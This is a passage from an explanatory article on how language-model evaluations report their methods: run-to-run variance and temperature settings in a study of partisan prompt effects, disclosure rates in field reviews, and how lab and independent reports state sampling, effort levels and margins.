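| Average of four runs, temperature 1 | +0.150 | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| One run, temperature 0 requested | +0.148 | −0.012 | 0.161 |

This check rules out run-to-run variance as the cause. The difference kept its sign for all six models, and no model's figure changed by more than 0.023 between the first run and the average of four. The choice of questions is also safer than in Hakim's study, because Törnberg and Schimmel picked them from human survey results before any model had answered.

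Unreadable answers probably don't matter much either. The researchers excluded them, which could cause bias if models refused more often in one condition. But one analysis of the 500 questions included 8,760 of a possible 9,000 answers, so only 2.7% were missing. That is far too few to explain an average fall of this size, though it could affect one model's result if most of the missing answers came from that model.

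The temperature-0 run is weaker evidence than it appears, because the requests went through a gateway, a service that passes them on to each model's provider, and Törnberg and Schimmel don't report whether every provider applied the setting. Two of the six models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, and OpenAI restricts temperature when its models reason. If a provider ignored the setting, the run was a fifth sampled run for that model. The finding would still be stable across repeats, but the run would provide no information about greedy decoding for that model.

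Repeating a prompt also doesn't test its wording. Each partisan identity had only one sentence, so another phrasing could change the size of the shift. Introductions that named a progressive or a conservative think tank produced a weaker version of the same lopsided pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but these are different cues rather than paraphrases.

The direction of the result is therefore much better supported than its headline ratio. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift towards conservatives was 8.0 times the shift towards progressives. They calculated that ratio from slightly different distances, 0.081 and 0.010, and a separate statistical model gave a ratio of about 13. In the table, the progressive shift is zero after four runs, so the ratio is undefined. The difference is a better single number because it stays between 0.150 and 0.161.

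Törnberg and Schimmel report that they ran their study in April 2026, but their methods section identifies the models by names such as "openai/gpt-4o", without dated versions, and gives no length limit. They have published their code and data, so a reader can look for the versions and the limit there.

### How often papers disclose these choices

Four reviews of applied research have tallied what authors report. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers studies that use language models for programming. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology* covers 246 studies. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covers 137, and *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 on cancer treatment decisions.

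| What the papers disclosed | Field | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Software engineering | 16.4% |
| Exact model version | Radiology | 27.6% |
| Date of access | Radiology | 35.8% |
| Date of queries | Health advice | 39.4% |
| Full prompts | Radiology | 41.1% |
| Full prompts | Health advice | 67.9% |
| All temperature and sampling settings | Tumour boards | 9.7% |
| Any refinement of the prompts | Software engineering | 46.5% |
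| A prompt-testing phase | Health advice | 0.7% |

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret. A paper that doesn't mention prompt testing may report results from the first prompt its authors wrote or from the best of twenty. With a 50-item test set, choosing the best of twenty could overstate accuracy by about nine points, and the published paper would look the same either way. Many of the health researchers probably did no tuning, since they wanted to know what a chatbot tells an ordinary user. One sentence giving the number of prompts tried would remove the ambiguity.

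Repeated runs are often missing as well. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed 672 programming benchmarks and found 205 from 2024 and 2025 alone with no repeated experiments. Collecting one answer per item on a large benchmark can be a reasonable use of the budget, as long as the authors report the interval.

### What laboratory reports state

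The evaluation reports that AI companies publish with new models describe decoding better than they describe prompts. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (May 2026) gives the model's exact identifier and states that, unless otherwise noted, scores use default sampling and a single attempt, with no voting among several answers. For smaller benchmarks, Google averages over "multiple trials". These general rules don't include the number of trials or the wording of any prompt, so a reader would need the notes on each benchmark for both.

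Anthropic is more specific about repeats. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5's scores were by default averaged over five trials, with default sampling and the highest effort level. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at the highest. A buyer planning to run the model at low effort would learn little from the 30.9% score.

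Small errors in such statements can mislead anyone trying to reproduce a result. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and two days later corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high".

Both companies take most of their competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still does this, though Anthropic ran some of the rival models itself. A row in a table of these scores can therefore combine results from different prompts, effort levels and numbers of trials. Readers also can't calculate a paired interval from the table, because that requires each model's score on each item.

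Independent testers avoid some of these problems by running the models themselves. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the default temperature, a limit of 128,000 output tokens and the highest effort level beside the scores. It also gives a margin for nearly every benchmark, but readers need to know what each margin covers. One score of 63.33% has a margin of ±0.00. This may mean repeated runs agreed exactly, but it can't include item sampling error, which is zero only when a model gets every item right or every item wrong.
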